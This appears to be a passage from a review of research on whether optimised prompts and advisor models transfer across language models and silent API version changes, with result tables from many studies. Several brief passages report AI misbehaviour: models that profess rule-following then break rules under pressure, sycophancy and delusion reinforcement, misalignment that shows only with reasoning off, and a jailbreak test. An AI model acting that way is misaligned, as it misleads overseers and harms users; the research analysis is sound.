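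The third table covers software tasks, and its prompts more closely resemble the advice in earlier sections. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) ran four small models, two sizes each of Qwen3 and Gemma 4, on the same problems with and without reasoning. They collected the cases where reasoning changed a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse. GPT-5.4-mini explained each case, and GPT-5.4 condensed the explanations into general advice that added about 56 tokens to the prompt. The transfer tests ran with reasoning switched off.

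The table below shows the average change in the percentage of problems solved. The last column counts the tests in which another model's prompt helped or hurt.

| Task | Score with the original prompt | Own prompt | Another model's prompt | Helped / hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's errors | 58.6 | +6.0 | +4.4 | 48 / 9 |
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 53.5 | +3.6 | +2.7 | 34 / 9 |
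| Predicting a program's output | 80.1 | +0.8 | −0.7 | 34 / 25 |
| Finding an input that fits | 66.6 | +3.5 | −0.7 | 32 / 25 |

Across all 228 tests, a model's own prompt added 3.5 points on average, and another model's prompt added 1.3. But few tests were close to that average. On the first two tasks, another model's prompt gave about three quarters of the gain a model got from its own, and on the other two it gave none. A lack of room to improve can't explain the failure on the last task, because the same models gained 3.5 points there from their own prompts.

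*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) also reports that most prompts still worked when moved to other models. Its method cuts the worked examples in a prompt down to the minimum one model needs to keep meeting the task's constraints, then runs the shortened prompt on five other models. The clearest exception was a prompt shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B with random sampling switched off, which failed on every other model.

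### Falling short of the recipient's own prompt

A customer who borrows a prompt may gain something and still do worse than with a prompt tuned for the new model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call this "model drifting". They define the transfer gap as the recipient's score with the donor's best prompt minus its score with its own best prompt. (They also propose a way of adapting prompts to close it.) These are their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

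| Recipient | Donor | With the donor's prompt | With its own prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4o | 92.27% | 98.37% | −6.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 68.70% | 79.47% | −10.77 |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 96.95% | 99.39% | −2.44 |

This comparison tests whether a borrowed prompt works as well as one tuned for the recipient. The recipient's score without any tuned prompt cancels out of the subtraction, so the gap equals the gain from the borrowed prompt minus the gain from the recipient's own. A gap of −6 could mean that the borrowed prompt added 10 points where a fresh one would have added 16, in which case it is still useful. It could also mean that the borrowed prompt took away 2 points where a fresh one would have added 4, in which case the recipient would do better without it. Wang and colleagues call the drift "both common and severe" in their abstract, but a large gap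 by itself doesn't show that a borrowed prompt does harm.

The sign of the gap also follows partly from how the gap is defined. If a recipient's own prompt is the best possible one, no borrowed prompt can beat it, so the gap can only be zero or negative. Real optimisers stop short of the best prompt, so a borrowed prompt sometimes does better. In the chess study, Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%, while the best of the optimisers working directly on DeepSeek reached 16.28% on average. Retraining for the new target may therefore not beat reusing old advice, at least when the search is short and noisy.

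The two middle columns of the software table show whether another model's prompt helped and whether it reached parity. It helped with predicting errors and writing code, but fell short of parity by 1.6 and 0.9 points respectively. On the other two tasks, on average, it neither helped nor reached parity.

### Why the direction of the move matters

In *Surrogate Fidelity* and *PromptBridge* alike, moving a prompt from model A to model B gives a different result from moving one from B to A. It is tempting to read this as proof that each prompt fits one model, but asymmetry has simpler causes. Suppose the gain from running donor i's prompt on recipient j is

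gain(i → j) = m + d_i + r_j + e_ij

where m is the average gain over the whole table, d_i is how good donor i's prompt is for models in general, r_j is how much recipient j benefits from prompts in general, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to the pairing. Even if every e_ij is zero, the table is asymmetric whenever some models supply better prompts than others or have more room to improve.

If the e terms were all zero, though, every recipient would rank the prompts in the same order, and in the chess results they do not. Flash Lite gained 7.57 points on average from prompts tuned for it with the best optimiser, while no model gained more than 3.10 from Jev's prompt. Five other models did better with Jev's prompt than with Flash Lite's, which lowered their scores. The order reverses between recipients, as it did in the invented example of checklists and principles, so some of the effect must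 come from the pairing of prompt and recipient.

The strength of the recipient may matter too. On HumanEval, Llama lost 10.77 points by using GPT-5's prompt, while GPT-5 lost only 2.44 by using Llama's, which suggests that a strong model copes better with unsuitable instructions. But GPT-5 started with a near-perfect score, and its failures rose proportionally more than Llama's. They increased fivefold, from 1 problem in 164 to 5, while Llama's error rate rose by about half.

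Other evidence on model strength is mixed. *S2LPP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues) reports that models of different sizes tend to prefer the same prompt templates for question answering, so a small model can choose templates for a larger one. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts from small models helped large ones but prompts from large models harmed small ones, and they found this pattern in only a few of their own pairings. A 2022 experiment on the order of examples in a prompt, cited in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), goes against *S2LPP*. The rankings of different orders by a 2.7-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter model had a correlation of only 0.05. The order of examples carries no information about the task, so models are less likely to agree on it than on a well-worded template.

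A strong recipient model may also have nothing to gain from an optimised prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna was among the better chess models at 31.72%, but none of the six optimisers raised its average score, even when working on it directly. One of them, which adds worked examples, lowered it to 23.20%. A team moving from a weaker model to one like this could lose its whole gain even if nothing went wrong in the transfer.

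*Surrogate Fidelity* also attempts to measure which recipients are easy to steer. For each problem, it compares the difference between the donor's and the recipient's usual confidence in an answer with how far the recipient's confidence moves under the donor's prompt. A correlation near 1 means the recipient moves towards the donor. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 14B, 0.43 for GPT-4.1, about zero for GPT-4o and −0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B.

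These figures probably overstate how far models imitate their donors. Both quantities subtract the recipient's starting confidence, so any prompt that makes a very confident model more moderate will produce a positive correlation, whoever the donor was. That would also explain why Qwen 2.5 14B moved towards all of its donors, though they came from four families. Moving towards a donor is also useful only if the donor is right.

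### Knowledge of the task and repairs for one model

As with an advisor's text, the parts of an optimised prompt that accurately describe the task should transfer better than the parts that compensate for one model's weaknesses. *Surrogate Fidelity* attributes its negative average to prompts that repair one model's failures.

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for prompts that extract product details, such as a laptop's screen size, from shop listings. They divide a prompt into the meaning of the task, the required structure of the output, and the conventions of a particular provider's interface. In their experience, the meaning of the task transfers reliably, but reusing the other two parts often leads to malformed or unstable output. As an example of an interface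 difference, Wang and colleagues note that Llama 3 has a special message role for calling tools that GPT models lack.

Leaving a prompt unadapted lowered scores only modestly in this case. On three of Amazon's Nova models with text input, an adapted prompt scored between 0.5 and 1.5 points higher than a standard one on F1, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model found. But Venkataraman and colleagues kept the part of the prompt about meaning fixed, so they didn't test whether rewriting it for each model would also help.

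Advice models mostly write about the task rather than the output format, which may help them avoid some of these failures. The prompts in the software study are the most similar to such advice. One of them tells the model to trace a program step by step on the actual inputs, check types and bounds, and report the earliest failure instead of guessing at later behaviour. Any programmer could use that advice, and prompts for this task transferred best. However, prompts for finding an input came from the same procedure and didn't transfer on average, so general wording alone doesn't ensure transfer.

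The chess prompts loosely fit the same distinction. The prompts from Flash Lite's best optimiser were mostly worked examples (78% of the characters), with some chess advice. GEPA, the best optimiser for Jev, tended to produce longer instructions about chess, along with formatting rules and a role for the model to play. Examples that suit one model might well transfer to another less effectively than written guidance would. However, Lesort and colleagues didn't test this by moving the parts separately, and Venkataraman and colleagues would expect the formatting rules in GEPA's prompts to transfer badly.

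In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, shortened prompts that kept more information tended to work better on other models. A plausible reason is that shortening removes text that the donor model doesn't need but another model might. An advisor trained with a reward that favoured brevity could similarly learn to leave out anything its training target already knew.

Faisal and colleagues found that prompts did not transfer better between models that make the same mistakes. A borrowed prompt fixed 21.3% of the problems that both the donor and recipient models had failed, compared with 47.3% of those that only the recipient had failed. Pairs of models with more similar patterns of failure also didn't gain noticeably more from each other's prompts.

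Two factors may distort these rates. Problems that both models fail are probably harder, so any prompt would fix fewer of them. Each model also answered each problem only once, with some randomness in its answers. A recipient that usually solves a problem will sometimes fail it by chance and then succeed on the next try, which counts as a repair by the prompt. The comparison doesn't support the idea that shared mistakes drive transfer, but it doesn't rule it out.

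Vera Zúñiga looked for a rule that would predict how a piece of text affects a model, and did not find one. His experiment gave the models no task. Each model started from two random tokens and repeatedly added the most likely next token, based only on the last two, and he recorded how often it ended up repeating one token for ever. Putting the same nine-token fragment in front raised this rate from 21% to 98% for one small model and lowered it from 57% to under 1% for another. He proposed five explanations, based on the kind of text or the kind of model, and each failed when he added more models or texts.

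The test was far from ordinary use: it involved small models reading tiny fragments, and for four of the six models the behaviour disappeared once they could see 16 tokens instead of 2. It still suggests that models respond differently to the same words for reasons beyond formatting and instruction-following. If so, a team can't expect to predict from a description of the old and new targets whether its advice will transfer, and has to test the advice on the new target.

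### Compliance when an agent's model changes

All the results so far concern performance on tasks. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) is closer to safety, comparing an agent's compliance under pressure when its underlying model is GLM, Gemma or DeepSeek. The compliance rate differed by only 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma and 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, and the difference between GLM and DeepSeek could be chance. All three models started between 93.8% and 97.1%, so none of them depended heavily on outside help to comply.

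The result again depended on the receiving model. Gemma responded most to the stored state that moved with the agent, and an agent moved to Gemma behaved more like it had on the old model. GLM barely responded to that state, and an agent moved to GLM behaved more like GLM on its own. An advisor attached to a target like GLM would have little influence on it, however well the advisor had worked with the previous model.

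## Records of how commercial APIs change

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose which models to compare, but an API customer's target model may change while its name stays the same. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, but only some of the differences they found come from new weights.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave eight tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. These are their results on seven of the tasks, in percent:

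| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers, correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | +26.6 |
| Counting "happy" numbers (an arithmetic puzzle), correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | +17.6 |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | +6.0 |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6 | 22.1 | about +2 |
| Multi-step questions using Wikipedia, correct | 1.2 | 37.8 | almost −9 |
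| Writing code, runs as delivered and passes tests | 52.0 | 10.0 | −20.0 |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6 | 82.4 | −0.8 |

On the eighth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these changes occurred because GPT-4 got worse at following instructions. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, so strict scoring explains part of the drop. When they told it not to write "sorry" or "as an AI model" in response to sensitive questions, it complied on 74% of them in March and 19% in June.

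GPT-4's compliance with three simple formatting instructions changed by 4 points or less, but its compliance with two combinations of them fell by 24 and 9.2 points. On the Wikipedia task, the March version did badly at least partly because it didn't use the format that the surrounding software expected. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, and a customer who had named the March snapshot would have kept its behaviour until OpenAI retired it. The study therefore doesn't document a silent change, although later work sometimes cites it as one. In *Test Before You Deploy*, for example, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) write that the drop in working code from 52% to 10% happened "without any version change".

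### A change of habit can be enough

Critics replied that some of these tests measured a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. The study's figures support this for code. The June version of GPT-4 tended to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the March version scored 52% and the June version 70%. With only 50 problems, the improvement could be chance, but there is no sign that GPT-4 got worse at programming.

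The prime-number result has a similar explanation. The prompt told the model to think step by step, and in March GPT-4 wrote out its working in responses that averaged 638 characters. In June, its responses averaged 4 characters and it called about 99% of the numbers composite, which is correct about half the time on a set that is half primes. Because it hardly ever wrote out the steps, the test can't show whether it could still carry them out.

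An advisor's gain depends on what the target does with the text it receives, so a change of habit can remove the gain even if the target's abilities are intact. "Think step by step" works like a fixed piece of advice, and Chen and colleagues measured how many points of accuracy it added for each version:

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
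| Prime numbers | +24.4 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +15.8 |
| Happy numbers | +56.6 | +3.2 | −1.6 | +20.6 |

Within three months, the same instruction lost nearly all its value for GPT-4, which had stopped following it, and became useful for GPT-3.5. Both versions of GPT-3.5 followed the instruction, but the March version tended to answer the prime-number questions before giving its reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help.

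GPT-4 also became safer by this study's measures. Chen and colleagues combined the 100 sensitive questions with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The share GPT-4 answered fell from 78% in March to 31% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell from 100% to 96%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4's responses shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140 because it stopped explaining its refusals. A corrector would therefore have had fewer dangerous answers to repair in June, and the refusals it received would have looked different from those in March.

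### Variation without a known update

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so different answers on two dates don't prove that the API changed. Some of this randomness is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and a temperature of 0 is supposed to make it always pick the most likely one. Answers can still vary at 0. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* attributes this mostly to the other requests a server processes at the same time, and to providers sending successive requests to different hardware.

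*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) measures how much answers vary when there is no known update. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's API and to a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on her own hardware. The table shows the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, followed in brackets by the average vocabulary overlap between pairs of answers.

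| Model and prompts | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, identical prompts | 0.24 (0.89) | 0.99 (0.52) |
| GPT-4o mini, slightly reworded prompts | 0.57 (0.63) | 1.00 (0.44) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identical prompts | 0.09 (0.97) | 0.99 (0.47) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, slightly reworded prompts | 0.27 (0.79) | 1.00 (0.40) |

The figure of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini means that 20 or 30 runs produced about five to seven distinct answers. Nicholson misreads it as meaning that the model gives a different output about a quarter of the time. A perfectly consistent model would still score 0.03 to 0.05, because the answer it repeats counts as one distinct answer. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every answer was different.

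These figures measure only wording, and two differently worded answers can be equally safe and useful. Nicholson left out refusals, so the study doesn't measure how often a model refuses a request on one run and answers it on the next. But it shows that comparing the text of two answers is a poor way to detect an update. The increase with reworded prompts matters for prompt rewriters and advice models, which may phrase their text differently each time.

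Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. For this task, they also ran each version twice, and 2.8% of answers changed between runs of the March version and 7.0% between runs of the June version. Most of the 27% therefore reflects a real difference between the versions.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this kind of control a null test and argues that drift studies need one. In his example, a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each rate came from 1,000 answers, the number of misaligned answers would rise from 4 to 9, which could easily happen by chance. Kaplan reviews several studies of deployed models and finds that none reports the smallest change it could have detected.

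The problem is worse for an advisor, because a change in its gain involves four scores. If each score is about 70% and comes from 100 separate requests, chance alone could make the gain appear to shift by about 18 points in either direction. Using the same requests each time narrows this range by an amount that depends on the models.

Some variation builds up over days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same political items repeatedly. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. For presidential actions, the extra difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points. After 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Sonnet and two settings of Opus had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. This was less than the gap between these models and the others on a single day, which was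 0.67 to 0.88 points. The measurements don't show that the providers changed anything, because they come from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, which may have increased the drift, according to the study.

The wording of a test question can also distort the result. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models, asking both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" and whichever option came last, regardless of what the question meant. An update that changed only this bias would look like a change in moral judgement on a yes-or-no test.

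### Testing which model an API serves

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so researchers can compare a commercial copy with the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from both and tested whether they could have come from the same distribution. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculated

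distance = average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate for altered models was 77.4%. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text.

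In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models across 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. At the 5% error rate used in the simulations, one would expect only one or two false alarms. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have.

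The audit compares each endpoint with a reference at one point in time, so it doesn't show how often endpoints change. The models it tested are also now old. It matters to advisors mainly because a team might test an advisor on a downloaded copy of a model and then use it with a hosted copy that behaves differently.

### Monitoring endpoints over time

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* provides the largest continuous record. It monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025, sending each one the single letter "x" every hour and recording the log probabilities of the answer's first token. It then compared average log probabilities in adjacent windows of 24 requests to find sudden jumps. The table combines observation time across each provider's endpoints.

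| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 endpoints, 34 involved open-weight models. At the average rate, an endpoint would change about once every 14 months. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

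If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the average rate, there would have been about six changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, so finding none is good evidence that they were more stable. But to avoid false alarms, the method flagged a change only when the average log probability moved by at least 1.0, which corresponds to token probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7. It could also miss a new safety filter that acts only on dangerous requests, because the answer to the prompt "x" would stay the same. The providers didn't include Anthropic or Google, so the record gives no information about Claude or Gemini on their own APIs.

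Some detected changes would not matter to a user. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later paper from the same research group, describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the model alternates between them, and even a small change to the weights can break the tie. The group sent such prompts to 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on 8 of them. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but the samples and methods differ too much to show a trend.

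The group could match one change to a provider's announcement. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model, so customers who kept using the old name received answers from the new model. Together AI recorded the change in its public changelog.

### Changes in GPT-5 and GPT-4o

These monitoring studies show that a model's output changed, but not whether it became safer or more harmful. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured harmful behaviour directly. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each. Graders recorded how often the target flattered the user, reinforced delusions or gave harmful advice, and how often it pushed back or suggested outside help.

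Kirgis and colleagues tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The exact size of the change is uncertain because the study used few scenarios and the human graders agreed only moderately. Still, the result shows that the behaviour a safety advisor is meant to influence can change greatly within two months under one model name. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise, because the name is an alias, not a fixed version.

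The evidence that a fixed snapshot changed is much weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as an evaluator for AI agents. A measure of how strongly two preferences were coupled averaged 1.176 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The study calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation".

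A statistical test on these runs can show that the two batches differ, but not why. Eight scores of exactly zero could also come from a change in response format that the study's software failed to handle. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found no change in the same snapshot on OpenAI's own API between June and December 2025. That doesn't rule out an update in 2026, but nobody has independently confirmed one.

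### Four causes of a changed answer

Chishti and colleagues list four reasons a hosted model's behaviour might change: new weights, new safety policies, changes in the serving system and ordinary randomness. A customer often can't tell which of these caused a change. Log-probability tracking doesn't distinguish new weights from changed infrastructure, and the test in *You've Changed* responds to an altered prompt as well as to a different model.

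Naming a snapshot is meant to keep a model's weights from changing. But customers who access a model through another company also depend on that company's policy, as users of Together AI's Mistral endpoint did.

**Safety layers and hidden instructions** can change while the weights stay the same, as Anthropic acknowledges for its safety classifiers. Providers can place a system prompt, which users don't normally see, ahead of the user's text to instruct the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that altered system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the third. All three incidents involved Grok on X, so they aren't evidence about xAI's API.

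Kirgis and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with the API suggests that the layers around a model can have a large effect on its behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The researchers assumed that both routes used the same underlying model, as OpenAI's documentation implied, but they couldn't check this.

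How much a model reasons before answering also matters. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, up to three quarters of it subtly harmful. Its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was switched on, but with reasoning off, the same weights gave more misaligned answers as the share of harmful advice grew. If this also happens in larger models, a provider or customer that cuts reasoning to save money could expose problems that earlier safety tests missed.

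**Serving faults** are changes the provider didn't intend. In 2025, Anthropic published an account of three such faults. According to Chishti and colleagues, they included routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and output corrupted by stray characters. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* adds that the faults went undetected for weeks. A fault like this is hard to find because most requests still work. If 16% of requests were going wrong, a team that checked ten at random would have a 17% chance of seeing only normal ones. Even if the fault removed an advisor's entire 20-point gain on the affected requests, the average gain would fall by only about 3 points.

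**Sampling variation** can look like one of the other causes. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest this points to a silent infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times. If the model made this mistake in one answer out of five on both days, all five runs would still pass about a third of the time, so a pass one day and a failure the next would not be surprising.

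## What a version change does to a tuned advisor

Nobody appears to have published a test of an advisor trained with one version of an API model and then used through later silent changes. Researchers can't schedule a silent change, but they could approximate one by training an advisor on one dated snapshot and testing it on the next. Asawa and colleagues transferred advisors from cheap models to GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which are newer and more expensive, so their results don't separate the effect of a new version from the effect of a higher tier.

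The nearest evidence comes from fixed prompts run on successive model versions, open models compared before and after an update, stored text moved between models, and providers' developer guides. None of it measures how much a trained advisor improves the same model before and after an update.

### Fixed prompts on five versions of GPT-3.5

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, ran four prompts on five versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. The task was to label a text as toxic or non-toxic. The two datasets were 1,000 web comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic.

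Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and dataset when every pairing of an older version with a newer one counted as a possible update. When only steps between consecutive releases counted, it fell in 16 of 32 (50%).

These figures describe prompts, not gains, but the study's design allows a rough estimate of gains too. The simplest prompt only asked for the label. Another added a description of what counts as toxic, and another added two labelled examples. Each addition works like a fixed piece of advice, so subtracting the simple prompt's accuracy gives the points that the advice added:

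| Version | Description, web comments | Description, GitHub | Examples, web comments | Examples, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `text-davinci-002` | +5.8 | −2.9 | +1.9 | −6.9 |
| `text-davinci-003` | +7.6 | −1.1 | +7.1 | 0.0 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` | +14.8 | +5.8 | −3.4 | +0.6 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` | +25.7 | +3.4 | +10.3 | −4.6 |
| `gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct` | +4.5 | +13.2 | +13.2 | +15.5 |

Only the step from `0301` to `0613` resembles a silent change, because OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` from the first snapshot to the second. On web comments, the two examples lowered performance by 3.4 points before that update and raised it by 10.3 points after it. On GitHub, their effect changed in the opposite direction, but the change amounts to about nine discussions and could be due to chance.

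In the same update, the accuracy gain from adding the description on web comments rose from 14.8 to 25.7 points. Accuracy with the description barely changed, from 91.5% to 92.8%. Most of the increase came from a drop in accuracy with the simple prompt, from 76.7% to 67.1%. A team that tracked only accuracy with the description would have missed that its application now depended far more on the description.

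The update from `text-davinci-002` to `text-davinci-003` may mostly have made the model less likely to call a text toxic. Labelling every web comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any prompt on any version, so low scores there mainly reflect false alarms. The update raised accuracy on web comments by 11.8 points on average and lowered it by 16.8 on GitHub, where toxic texts were common. Flagging fewer texts would produce both results. Ma and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's new training method for `text-davinci-003` caused the differences, which is compatible with this explanation. An advisor that had learned to make the older model flag fewer texts would then have pushed the newer one towards missing toxic texts.

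The model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs for 63.8% of the answers that turned from right to wrong, so sampling noise doesn't explain most of these changes.

### New mistakes behind an unchanged score

An update can change which questions a model gets wrong without changing its accuracy. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) counted "negative flips", questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one answers wrongly. For each task, they trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, and retrained it the same way after each update of the underlying open model.

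When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of all questions flipped from right to wrong, and slightly more flipped from wrong to right. About 38% of the updated model's mistakes were on questions the old model had answered correctly. Answers flipped even where accuracy clearly improved. On GSM8K, the school word problems, accuracy rose from 24.45% to 33.09%, but the new model failed about a third of the problems the old one had solved. The retrained adapter, as well as the new base model, may have caused some of these flips.

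Echterhoff and colleagues also count the cases where both versions are wrong in different ways. They argue that users develop ways of coping with a model's mistakes, and that new mistakes upset these habits even if the number of mistakes stays the same. A trained advisor is also a way of coping with a model's mistakes. If it learned to correct the old version's errors, it may not be able to correct the new version's, even when accuracy is unchanged and the target has just as much room to improve.

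How much this matters depends on whether the new version makes new kinds of mistakes. A corrector that learned to spot arithmetic slips can fix one the new version makes, even in a problem the old version solved. In Faisal and colleagues' software experiments, prompts did not transfer better between models with similar failures, which also suggests that shared mistakes matter less than one might expect.

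The *MUSCLE* method reduces negative flips by up to 40% by training the new model's adapter to stay close to the old model where the new one would otherwise go wrong. The method requires access to the weights, so a provider could use it but a customer with only API access could not.

### Stored text that outlives its model

Agents often keep notes between sessions, and a new model inherits them when it replaces the old one. These notes resemble advice because one model writes them and another has to use them. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, swapped notes between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These models come from different companies, so the experiment tests a replacement rather than a version update.

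Each model condensed 48 invented histories into notes, and both models then answered 160 questions about each history. The correct answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training.

| Model answering | With its own notes | With the other model's notes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 |

In the table, both models did better with Qwen's notes than with Llama's, and the advantage was only 3.4 points larger for Qwen itself. This supports the simpler reading that Qwen wrote better notes, although Goyal and Ray describe the notes as highly coupled to the model that wrote them. In a calibration test, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, and Llama's kept 64.5%.

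Missing content explained about 80% of the accuracy lost with notes. Restyling the notes to suit the model reading them recovered none of that loss, although that test was only partial. When both models filled in a fixed set of fields instead, it made almost no difference which model wrote the entries. If an advisor's text mainly states facts, such as a user's preferences, a complete and accurate statement should therefore still be useful after an update. The results are weaker evidence about advice on how to behave, because the questions tested only recall.

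*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* tested text about behaviour. Its stored state described a "compliance-aware" assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and included three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, so it amounts to a fixed piece of safety advice.

The text raised Gemma's compliance under pressure from 91.2% to 97.1%. It lowered GLM's by 0.2 points and raised DeepSeek's by 1.2, both within the range of chance. GLM broke the rules in about 6% of runs with or without the text, so it had a little room to improve but didn't. These models come from different families, and an update within one family might change less.

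The researchers also tried adding a paragraph that told the agent its underlying model had been updated and that it should hold to its documented principles, but this made no significant difference to any model. When asked beforehand how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, all the agents expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including the agents that then broke them. Asking an updated target whether it will follow the advisor's guidance is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does.

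### Instructions that providers tell developers to remove

Anthropic and OpenAI publish guides for moving prompts from an older model to a newer one, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to a separate page for each model it lists. The guides give few measurements and cover announced successors, not silent changes. But providers have a commercial reason to make an upgrade sound easy, so their lists of old instructions that now cause trouble deserve some weight. Advice models and prompt rewriters produce much the same kind of text as those instructions.

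Some of those instructions correct a fault that the new model no longer has. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work without prompting, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* recommends deleting lines such as "double-check your answer" because they lead to excessive checking. Deleting them saves tokens with no loss of quality. If an advice model was trained with a target that checked its work less, and learned to request a final check every time, that advice would now mainly raise the customer's bill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* describes how outdated instructions can also reduce quality. Older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed the help, and with GPT-5.5 this can restrict the model's search for a solution or make its answers mechanical.

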